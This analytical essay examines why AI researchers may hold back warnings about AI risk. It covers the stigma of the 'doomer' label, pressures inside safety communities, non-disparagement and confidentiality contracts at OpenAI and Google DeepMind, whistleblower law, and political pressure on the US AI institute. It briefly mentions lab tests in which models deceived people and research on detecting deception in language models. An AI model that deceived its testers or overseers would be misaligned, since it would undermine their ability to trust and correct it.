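There is no agreed p(doom) above which someone counts as a doomer. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher interviewed by Kokal in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, described the term as a casual name for a long-standing strain of opinion among AI developers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, some by asking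 respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent could therefore still be called a doomer.

### How talk of human-level AI became disreputable

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His prediction was wrong. Funders cut their support for AI research in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods that researchers call AI winters.

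In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment for New Scientist in April 2023, Krueger writes that he first assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural. Several rounds of hype had come to nothing, so researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers considered them ignorant and dismissed their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, many of these researchers did not know the arguments about the danger.

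This is one worried insider's explanation for the lack of concern among others in the field. The same history also gives researchers a legitimate reason for doubt, since earlier forecasts of human-level AI were wrong.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside gave a similar account in 2022. They called "safety" and "value alignment" generally toxic words in machine learning, and said that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious. They compared human-level AI to nuclear fusion, which also has a long record of broken promises. They thought companies tolerated the subject better than universities did. They partly blamed safety researchers, who they thought had complained a lot and contributed few good papers. By Hendrycks's count, about 2 percent of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, concerned safety.

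Their description of attitudes rests mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. A reader objected that AI researchers had sounded friendlier in a 2016 survey. The reply was that people can agree an argument points to an important problem without respecting those who work on it, and that over 60 percent of the survey's respondents gave the problem low priority.

### What researchers told Vael Gates

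Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented AI researchers with the arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates recruited them by emailing people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and did not mention risks from advanced AI in the invitation. The 97 interviews took place in February and March 2022.

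| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Thought human-level AI would come eventually | 75% |
| Accepted, at some point in the call, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous | 58% (55 of 95) |
| Might be interested in working on alignment | 24% (13 of 55) |
| Reported five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 51% |

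Most of these researchers do not sound as if they were hiding a fear. More than half had not heard of alignment, though some may have known the concern under another name, and most had never thought about AI 50 years ahead. Gates found that they were often frustrated with the public's picture of AI, which they associated with the *Terminator* films. Those who rejected the arguments usually gave technical reasons, such as that engineers would test systems before release or that human-level AI would need methods nobody had yet invented. Few of those who turned down alignment work cited their reputation. They had other priorities or did not think they could contribute. One had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community of others doing it.

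Researchers probably accept the arguments less readily than the interviews suggest. Gates is personally worried about AI and argued back when people disagreed, and it is easier to agree with a polite interviewer than to repeat the view to a head of department. The largest group of interviewees, 38 of the 97, were PhD students. Gates also did not set out to measure harm to careers, so the lack of complaints about stigma is only weak evidence that there was no stigma.

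### Where a career cost could arise

The label could hurt researchers most in hiring, but the only evidence is testimony. A direct test would send search committees matched applications that differ only in whether the candidate mentions extinction risk, but it is hard to find anyone who has tried this. Krueger became a professor at Cambridge and helped to set up UK AISI. He later told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His career shows that open concern need not end an academic career, but candidates whom committees rejected for the same views would be much harder to find.

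The big conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer can usually hold only the topic against a paper. When the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently judge a tenth of the submissions in 2014, each committee rejected 57 percent of the papers that the other accepted. Chance alone would have given 77.5 percent. With decisions this inconsistent, a mild distaste for talk of extinction could get a borderline paper rejected without anyone noticing, and an author could easily mistake bad luck for prejudice.

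There is second-hand testimony about invitations and standing at conferences. Sara Hooker, then head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat in May 2023 that the few researchers who discussed existential threats at the recent ICLR conference said they felt marginalised. Hooker thinks the topic gets too much attention, so she had no obvious reason to invent their discomfort.

An adviser with a doomer's reputation might also struggle to recruit students. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that students mostly work on whatever their adviser has grants for, so a few reluctant professors could keep many students away from a topic. But MATS, a donor-funded training programme, now rejects more than 90% of applicants, which suggests that willing students are no longer scarce.

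The wish to seem rigorous is the best-documented motive for reticence, because one researcher has described acting on it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a research agenda under headings such as robustness and monitoring. The following year, Hendrycks wrote that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and he revisited many of the same problems with that risk as the reason to solve them. Leaving that discussion out of the paper was a mild case of reticence, since he soon explained the choice publicly under his own name. His account shows that he expected a cold reception, but not how a franker paper would have been received.

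### From 2023 to 2026

After Hinton left Google in May 2023, he and Bengio signed the statement on extinction risk along with hundreds of others. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard criticized the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), but agreed that the subject went mainstream that year, reaching Downing Street and a White House strategy document. A doctoral student could now cite the most famous people in the field, which made it harder for a professor to dismiss the concern as a sign of ignorance.

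By the end of 2025 the mood at conferences seemed different. Landymore's *Fear and Loathing* relays Alex Reisner's report in The Atlantic that AI doom was on many scientists' minds at NeurIPS in San Diego. Two and a half years earlier, Hooker had called extinction a "fringe topic" at ICLR. Two people's impressions of different crowds are weak evidence of how far opinion moved.

Outside universities, people used the label to attack political opponents. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the names of what he called a campaign to demoralise society. In August 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no leading model had rapidly improved itself and left its rivals behind. Andreessen's claim is harder to check against events than Sacks's because it is mostly about his opponents' character.

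Critics of the AI industry also use the word "doomer". In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) group doomers with boosters because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. A researcher who warns of extinction can therefore expect the label both from investors who want AI built faster and from scholars who think the industry oversells it.

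Ridicule has also continued since press coverage shifted. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) describes a talk by a left-wing technology critic. The audience laughed when wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other.

### Stigma or scientific judgement

Members of a field may hold a topic in low regard because they have examined its claims and found them poor, which few people would call a stigma. Several researchers made this case about extinction risk in 2023. Hooker said the public debate was "almost a topsy-turvy world" because it treated a view that most researchers did not hold as the dominant one. She did not object to some people working on long-term risks, but thought too many were doing so given how poorly anyone can estimate such risks. Dietterich told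 VentureBeat that most AI researchers outside deep learning thought the press and industry were wildly overreacting to the fluency of chatbots.

On this view, the career pressure ran the other way. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that research money and attention are limited even if worry is not, and that people already suffering harm from AI were going unheard. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face thought the heavy attention to extinction put social pressure on researchers who study current harms. He was tempted to write a counter-letter but preferred to get on with his work. If many sceptics made the same choice, a list of prominent signatories would make the field look more worried than it was.

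The sceptics also had arguments about the risk itself. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* contends that a rogue AI would face many physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene. In an October 2026 letter quoted by Alexander, Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he need only assume this trend will at some point pass human ability. Their disagreement is about AI, and can be explained without a theory about either man's career.

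A hiring committee may reject an applicant who takes extinction risk seriously because its members sincerely think the risk is nonsense or because they are afraid of looking foolish. The reason may make little difference to the applicant, who loses the post either way. But it matters to anyone trying to judge the risk from the field's silence, which is much weaker evidence if researchers are quiet because they fear their colleagues' reactions.

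A secret ballot would help show whether researchers who don't voice alarm fear the doomer label or judge the risk to be low. If they give a higher p(doom) in the ballot than under their own names, and each believes the others are unworried, the department shows pluralistic ignorance. Matching answers would suggest that they judge the risk to be low, although researchers who absorbed the field's attitudes as students might sincerely report them in private too.

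An experiment on peer review could be more revealing. Two hundred reviewers would score a paper on detecting deception in language models, with identical experiments and results but different introductions. Half would read that the method could help prevent human extinction, and half that it could make customer service more reliable. If the extinction version scored a full point lower, reviewers would be penalising the motivation. A third version should promise that the method will help AI cure cancer, because reviewers could fairly mark down any grandiose introduction. If they penalised the extinction version but not the cancer version, a general dislike of speculation would be hard to accept as the explanation.

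Researchers' reactions to new evidence are also informative. Those who told Gates that human-level AI would never come most often said they could not see it arising from current progress. AI has since improved enormously, so someone whose doubt rested on slow progress should now be less sure. Someone who mainly disliked the subject might instead have found a new objection. But this progress does not address other grounds for doubt, such as the belief that engineers will catch dangerous behaviour in testing.

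Existing evidence favours a mixture of disagreement, unfamiliarity and reticence. Gates's interviews show a good deal of the first two, and a later survey by Severin Field also found many experts unfamiliar with basic safety concepts. Hendrycks's paper and the discomfort at ICLR suggest that some worried people held back. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

### Pressure inside safety communities

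In communities organised around AI safety, a low p(doom) may be the embarrassing view. Hendrycks and Woodside, who are themselves concerned about AI risk, warned that people in effective altruism and the related rationalist movement have an incentive to believe that the most important research happens in their own circles, because most of their connections are there. Someone whose friends, housemates and employer all expect a catastrophe risks harming her friendships, home life and career if she concludes that they are wrong.

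The evidence for this pressure is also mostly testimony. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, Valentine (2025) suggested that members should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world still looked much the same in 2028. He added that he did not mean to challenge the focus now, and that he had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. These caveats read as if he expected resistance, but his polite dissent was popular at least on that forum, where readers voted the post up to a score of 228.

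In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter urged members to stigmatise and ostracise people who work at AI companies, including those working on safety, as "traitors to our species". Others objected to calling people evil, though one of them agreed that most staff at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history. A safety researcher who wanted to join a lab because she thought the risk was only 2 percent might keep that opinion to herself there. In the same discussion, Soares claimed that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger "really small". Other members corrected him, and one recalled a former member with a p(doom) of around 1 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament was even lower.

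These communities also punish high estimates to some extent. Soares complains of "turf wars" between people who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 90 percent and people who put it at about 25 percent. He thinks the first group sometimes sound hesitant because they fear seeming overconfident to the second. A survey that asked members to give their own p(doom) and guess their colleagues' would test this better. The company AE Studio has done something similar with other beliefs of alignment researchers.

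### Does embarrassment teach listeners to dismiss the danger?

The label may also do harm by changing how worried people talk. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that listeners pick up a speaker's social cues. They learn that believing in extinction is shameful if she mentions it that way, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as an obvious, serious problem. Apologetic warnings would then create the ridicule that speakers fear, which would make the next speaker more apologetic.

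He uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks the real problem is, which a person can do politely. He objects when someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small, or talks only about terrorists making bioweapons. The "even if" phrasing is reticence as defined here, because it leads the audience to think the speaker's estimate of the risk is lower than it is.

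Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he presented it while asking readers to pre-order his book with Yudkowsky. At a dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their bluntly titled book. Five gave strong praise, one a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book privately. So the requests succeeded most with people outside the profession where the label would do the most harm.

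A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, supported him in the comments. PauseAI had tried to recruit people over issues such as copyright, but got no response from a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI. The campaigner now thinks the risk of extinction should come first.

Others who take the risk seriously argued for caution. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not share it. Listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, or see him as an ideologue, and they find it harder to say that they disagree. He advises people to state their concerns plainly and point out which parts are contentious. Another commenter, arguing as someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, said he could not honestly say that AI development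 should just stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse.

They also disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to make the threat of extinction explicit. One drafter concluded from the veto that even the milder bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary business regulation because the drafters had not stated its purpose in the text. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations. Shlegeris thinks a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass, and that politicians have since become more receptive mainly because AI has improved.

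Boldness alone does not seem to be enough to get warnings about AI taken seriously. wennerberg thinks Hubinger announced his extinction estimate as if it were a fun little fact, while Shlegeris obscured his own warning with dry qualifications. The Stop AI protesters, who warn on their posters that AI will kill us all, avoid both faults and show no embarrassment, but wennerberg finds that few people outside the worried community take such claims very seriously.

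An experimenter could test Soares's claim by having one actor deliver the same warning confidently to some audiences and apologetically to others, including at least one audience of machine learning professors, then asking each audience how likely it thinks the danger is. Senators have no say in whether a speaker gets tenure. A doctoral student who follows Soares's advice in front of her examiners takes a risk that he, as president of a nonprofit that warns of this danger, does not.

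## Contracts, shares and other employer constraints on speaking

An AI company can sue its researchers, dismiss them, withhold their shares or block their papers. A professor who thinks talk of extinction is silly can make a doctoral student's career harder, but can't sue her for it. Journalists and former employees have published some of the contracts that give companies these powers, so there is firmer evidence of what the restraints are than there is for the "doomer" label as a constraint on speaking. There is much less evidence of how many people the restraints silence.

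### Confidentiality and publication review

Nearly every company requires its staff to agree to keep its secrets. A confidentiality term usually stops a researcher from revealing details such as how an unreleased model behaved in a test, but leaves her free to say that she is worried. This can make her warning less persuasive, because her audience cannot see the evidence for it.

Some terms are much broader. A Google product manager sued the company in 2016 over agreements that, according to his complaint, covered "any information in any form" about Google that was not generally known. He claimed that this essentially barred workers from discussing the company even with each other (Fortune, 2016). Google later settled claims over its confidentiality rules in California without admitting wrongdoing, according to SHRM's *Google Settles Claims Related to Workplace Confidentiality Policy*.

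OpenAI's security team built a tool to identify leakers, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that supports insiders at AI companies. The tool was a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and the team used it to work out which employees had seen the information in a news story based on a leak. Such a tool mainly deters people who hope to stay anonymous, and matters less to someone who has already decided to resign and speak under her own name.

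Companies also review papers before their researchers can submit them for publication. Managers may want to protect a commercial advantage, keep dangerous details out of print or avoid embarrassment, and an author can't always tell which. The company can fire a researcher who publishes without permission. Review probably affects researchers who want to return to a university most, because they need publications to get hired.

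The best-known dispute is over a 2020 paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. Her manager approved it, but executives then blocked it. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google said the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation. AIWI lists an anonymous report that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's economic harms, although AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of its cases. Neither case was about extinction. Labs do publish some unflattering results, including tests in which their models deceived people, so review has not stopped all evidence of danger from being published.

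### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause goes further than a confidentiality term because it can forbid criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept such a clause for life. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she added that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

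Employees normally expect to keep shares that have vested. OpenAI's original employment papers, however, required departing employees to sign a "general release" or give up their vested stake. A general release usually means that an employee gives up legal claims against the company. OpenAI's also included a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, and employees learned what they had to sign only when they were leaving. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the ban was unenforceable because contract law generally does not allow one side to impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. That argument was made without seeing the contracts, and a departing employee who relied on it would have risked losing her vested stake.

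The arrangement became public after one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back vested shares in future. It removed the clause against criticising the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

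AIWI cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former OpenAI employees bound by the agreements and only five publicly confirmed as released. Others may have been released without announcing it. In a Future of Life Institute survey published in 2025, OpenAI said it now had non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. It also said its confidentiality clauses could still limit some public disclosures, but not reports to managers or regulators.

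In July 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders also objected to agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

Even if Altman was right that nobody lost vested shares, the threat of losing them may have kept people quiet. But nobody knows how many of the 500 had any criticism to make.

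The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled the public. Until May 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that its former employees might be silent because of the agreement rather than because they had no criticisms.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC in October 2026 that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing military work. She said her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, though she was already criticising it to journalists. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter to colleagues, in which she called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

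Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work earlier that month, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing. He said he had formally raised the problem internally in September and nothing had changed.

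Liguori's interview led other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of employees joined an internal online discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays their argument that the public can often learn about AI's harms only from insiders.

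On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part that applies after employment ends, but only for new hires. Because existing contracts did not change, current employees must rely on an internal assurance that a later executive might try to reverse. Staff told the Post they wanted Google to change the contracts themselves. New hires still accept a ban on criticism while they work there.

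The clause bars criticism of Google. A researcher could probably tell a newspaper that superintelligence may kill everyone without breaking the clause, but she would probably break it by saying that Google was handling the danger recklessly. Contracts like this push people toward general warnings, which don't help the public judge which company is being careless. A cautious employee may avoid general warnings too, since she cannot be sure what a lawyer would count as criticism of the company.

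### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause would hold up in court and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Whatever Google intended, a worker has good reason to fear the clause even though she would probably win in court, because she would have to hire a lawyer and spend months in a dispute with one of the world's richest companies, perhaps while applying for jobs at its rivals.

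The threat need not be likely. In the earlier model, an immediate cost of 0.5 raised a speaker's threshold for warning from 10 percent to 15. A 5 percent chance of a lawsuit ten times as bad for her as a false alarm has the same effect, so she would stay silent about a danger she puts at 12 percent. (These are invented numbers.)

The best evidence that contract terms can deter employees even where courts won't enforce them comes from non-compete clauses, which bar employees from moving to a competitor. Evan Starr and two colleagues surveyed about 11,500 American workers and reported in 2020 that those with such clauses changed jobs less, even in states whose courts do not enforce them. Employees' beliefs about the law and the chance of a lawsuit seemed to matter more than the law itself. An employee deciding whether to criticise an employer faces the same uncertainty, although the study looked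 at job changes rather than speech.

Technology companies sometimes enforce such terms. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her promoting it. Transformer reports that at a London event months later, she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. An AI researcher who hears about this may reasonably doubt a promise from her own employer never to do the same.

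### Unvested shares, share listings and influence

Dismissal can be very expensive even when vested shares are safe, because shares usually vest over several years and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Most OpenAI staff have no fixed term of employment, so the company can dismiss them at short notice. Recent recruits with large share awards have the most to lose. Former employees of a private company have a different worry, since they may be able to sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale and invites them to take part.

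A share listing adds a temporary restraint. US securities law limits what a company, and people speaking for it, may say outside the official prospectus to stir up interest in the shares. If they say too much, the regulator can delay the listing, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 listing, Google had to add all of it to its registration documents. Lawyers often tell everyone at a company about to list to avoid journalists until a few weeks after trading starts.

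These rules exist to restrain promotion, and a warning of extinction is unlikely to help sell shares. But if critics are right that talk of danger advertises a model's power, a careful lawyer might want to stop such warnings too. It is unclear what Anthropic told its staff before its listing in November 2026. Hubinger and Marks posted their support for Coxon's warning that September, so any guidance they had by then did not stop them from speaking.

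Some researchers keep quiet in public, though no contract requires it, because they hope to change decisions from inside. A safety researcher who might persuade her colleagues to delay a dangerous model next year has a good reason not to anger them now. This hope probably restrains senior people most, because they have the most influence to lose. It is also a convenient excuse for someone who only wants to keep a well-paid job, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive is the real one.

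Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until he resigned in June 2026. Before leaving, he sent a proposal about military uses of AI to Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it, Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), and Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that its managers had insisted it would not sign. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. That is a small effect for someone with direct access to the chief executive, but published accounts may underrepresent internal successes, because researchers who succeed have less reason to write about their efforts.

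### What whistleblower law protects

British law limits what DeepMind's clause can do. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a contract term void insofar as it stops a worker from making a "protected disclosure". To make one, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other failures. The rest of the clause remains in force, so section 43J would not protect a former employee who simply called Google greedy on a podcast.

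Suppose a researcher thinks a planned training run has a 5 percent chance of producing a system that nobody can control. Her company has carried out every test it promised, and no law forbids the run. Her protection depends on where she works and whom she tells.

| Law | If she tells an authority | If she tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act | Possibly protected, as a danger to health or safety | Only under stricter conditions, such as having told her employer first |
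| California's SB 53 | Protected if her job is to manage such risks and the danger is "specific and substantial" | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Protected if she has reason to believe the run breaches EU law | Usually only after an official report has failed, and for the same breaches |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be protected if the danger is "substantial and specific" | Not protected |

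The British test covers dangers that are present or "likely", and in 2004 an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not, in a case about a breach of legal duty. The company could argue that 5 percent falls far short of that. She could answer that a 5 percent chance of killing people already endangers them, as a driver who runs a red light endangers pedestrians even if he usually misses them. It is uncertain which argument a tribunal would accept.

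SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to addressing her problem because its protection can apply even when no law has been broken. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines to include incidents that could kill more than 50 people. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the danger may not be covered. Transformer notes that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

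AIWI explained in a comment under *Call on AI Companies* (AIWI, 2025) that employees who reported a breach of their company's own safety policy generally had no legal protection, because such policies were voluntary. California's SB 53 narrowed this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so ignoring the framework can now be a violation that staff may report.

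The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who thought a training run too dangerous could therefore argue that her employer had not reduced the risk enough. If the employer had met its obligations, she would have little to report, even if she still thought the run too dangerous.

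Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Late that year, Transformer wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass soon, and in 2026 AIWI still described it as proposed. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that even a law based on public health might not clearly cover unfamiliar dangers such as AI persuasion.

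Federal law also protects American workers who report securities fraud. That protection is stronger at listed companies, so Anthropic's listing gives its staff some new legal cover. It could protect a researcher who reported that Anthropic had falsely told shareholders it had completed safety tests, but not one who reported a dangerous project that the company had truthfully disclosed to them.

### Company policies and the case for secrecy

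Companies have good reasons to protect some information. Rivals and foreign governments want a lab's training methods, and a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make one. Staff who report a fault internally can also reach people with the knowledge and authority to fix it. OpenAI published a revised policy in January 2026 and said rigorous debate is essential to making AI safe. OpenAI (2026) lists AI safety among the issues staff may raise, alongside legal violations and breaches of company policy.

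Most whistleblowers seem to prefer raising concerns internally first. AIWI cites data from the US securities regulator showing that about three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation.

The need to protect secrets justifies confidentiality terms much better than bans on criticism, since a person can call a company reckless without revealing any secrets. A company may be right that former employees sound authoritative and that it cannot always rebut them without disclosing secrets, but a lifetime ban also covers criticisms it could easily answer. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

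An internal channel is only useful if staff trust it. Transformer points out that OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Some insiders told AIWI that they did not know their company's procedures or that they expected subtle consequences for using them.

In July 2025, AIWI found that OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published one too, and OpenAI has expanded its own to 13 pages. When OpenAI released the revised policy, AIWI noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. One company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, had responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

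The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, with averages of 4.9 for Google, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. Google ranked first about a year before its British staff publicly protested against the lifetime clause. A company's whistleblowing policy can score comparatively well even when its employment contracts require staff to keep quiet.

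### What happened to insiders who spoke

AIWI has also documented what happened to six named insiders from AI and large technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and AIWI credits each with some change at their company. Three later founded AI accountability organisations. One still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

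A researcher can't estimate her odds from these six cases. AIWI chose them from more than 70 and relied on public sources, so people whose complaints led nowhere are probably missing. It also found 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. The preference for anonymity suggests that insiders expect punishment, but it isn't evidence that this expectation is correct.

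Some people criticise their employer by name and keep their jobs. After Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work, more than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that several criticised it in the press and on social media. Liguori, one of the critics, told Bloomberg that the company had merely encouraged staff to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. There are no reports that Google punished her for this, and she stayed until she resigned in October. Google says it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

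Other Google employees fared worse. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that the company fired dozens of people in 2024 who had spoken out against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Those dismissals followed sit-ins at Google offices, so they may be better evidence of the risk of occupying an office than of the risk of giving an interview. A British engineer has also brought a legal claim that DeepMind forced him out after he protested and blew the whistle, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*. DeepMind disputes his account.

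A few dismissals may influence employees more than the hundreds of signatures that brought no reported punishment. Liguori had criticised Google by name and kept her job for months, yet she told the BBC that her colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk".

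## Political pressure on government AI institutes

Government scientists have no company shares to lose, but politicians decide who runs their institute, how much it can spend and often what it may publish. A minister who dislikes warnings about AI can discourage them without ordering anyone to falsify a test. He can remove some dangers from the institute's mandate, or appoint a director who has no interest in them. He can cut the budget, or dismiss a few people as a warning to the rest. He can ask for tests of foreign models but not domestic ones. If a test still produces an unwelcome result, he can require approval for publications and withhold it indefinitely for that one. Companies also have power over the institutes, because testers usually need the developers' permission to see unreleased models.

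### The American institute's mandate, leaders and money

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In a department announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called safe AI a public safety imperative.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The same month, journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recent recruits. The first dismissals were far fewer, but the reports would have worried staff at the institute, which was barely a year old and where nearly all of them were recent recruits. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and made reducing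 "ideological bias" in models a priority.

In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new mandate still covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden malicious behaviour in models. It added foreign AI systems, and the published list of tasks did not mention loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave a less political reason for the change of focus, arguing in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that CAISI should concentrate on technical standards because NIST is good at them.

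CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in their reports and on their websites. The terminology is meant to reflect "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people", according to the order as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Scientists can still report bad test results using this vocabulary, but it is poorly suited to warnings.

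Staff probably took a stronger signal from appointments. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him when they realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. If so, they objected to his former employer rather than to anything he had said about risk. But few people outside the frontier labs know how to test a frontier model, so the removal could deter many of the candidates CAISI most needs.

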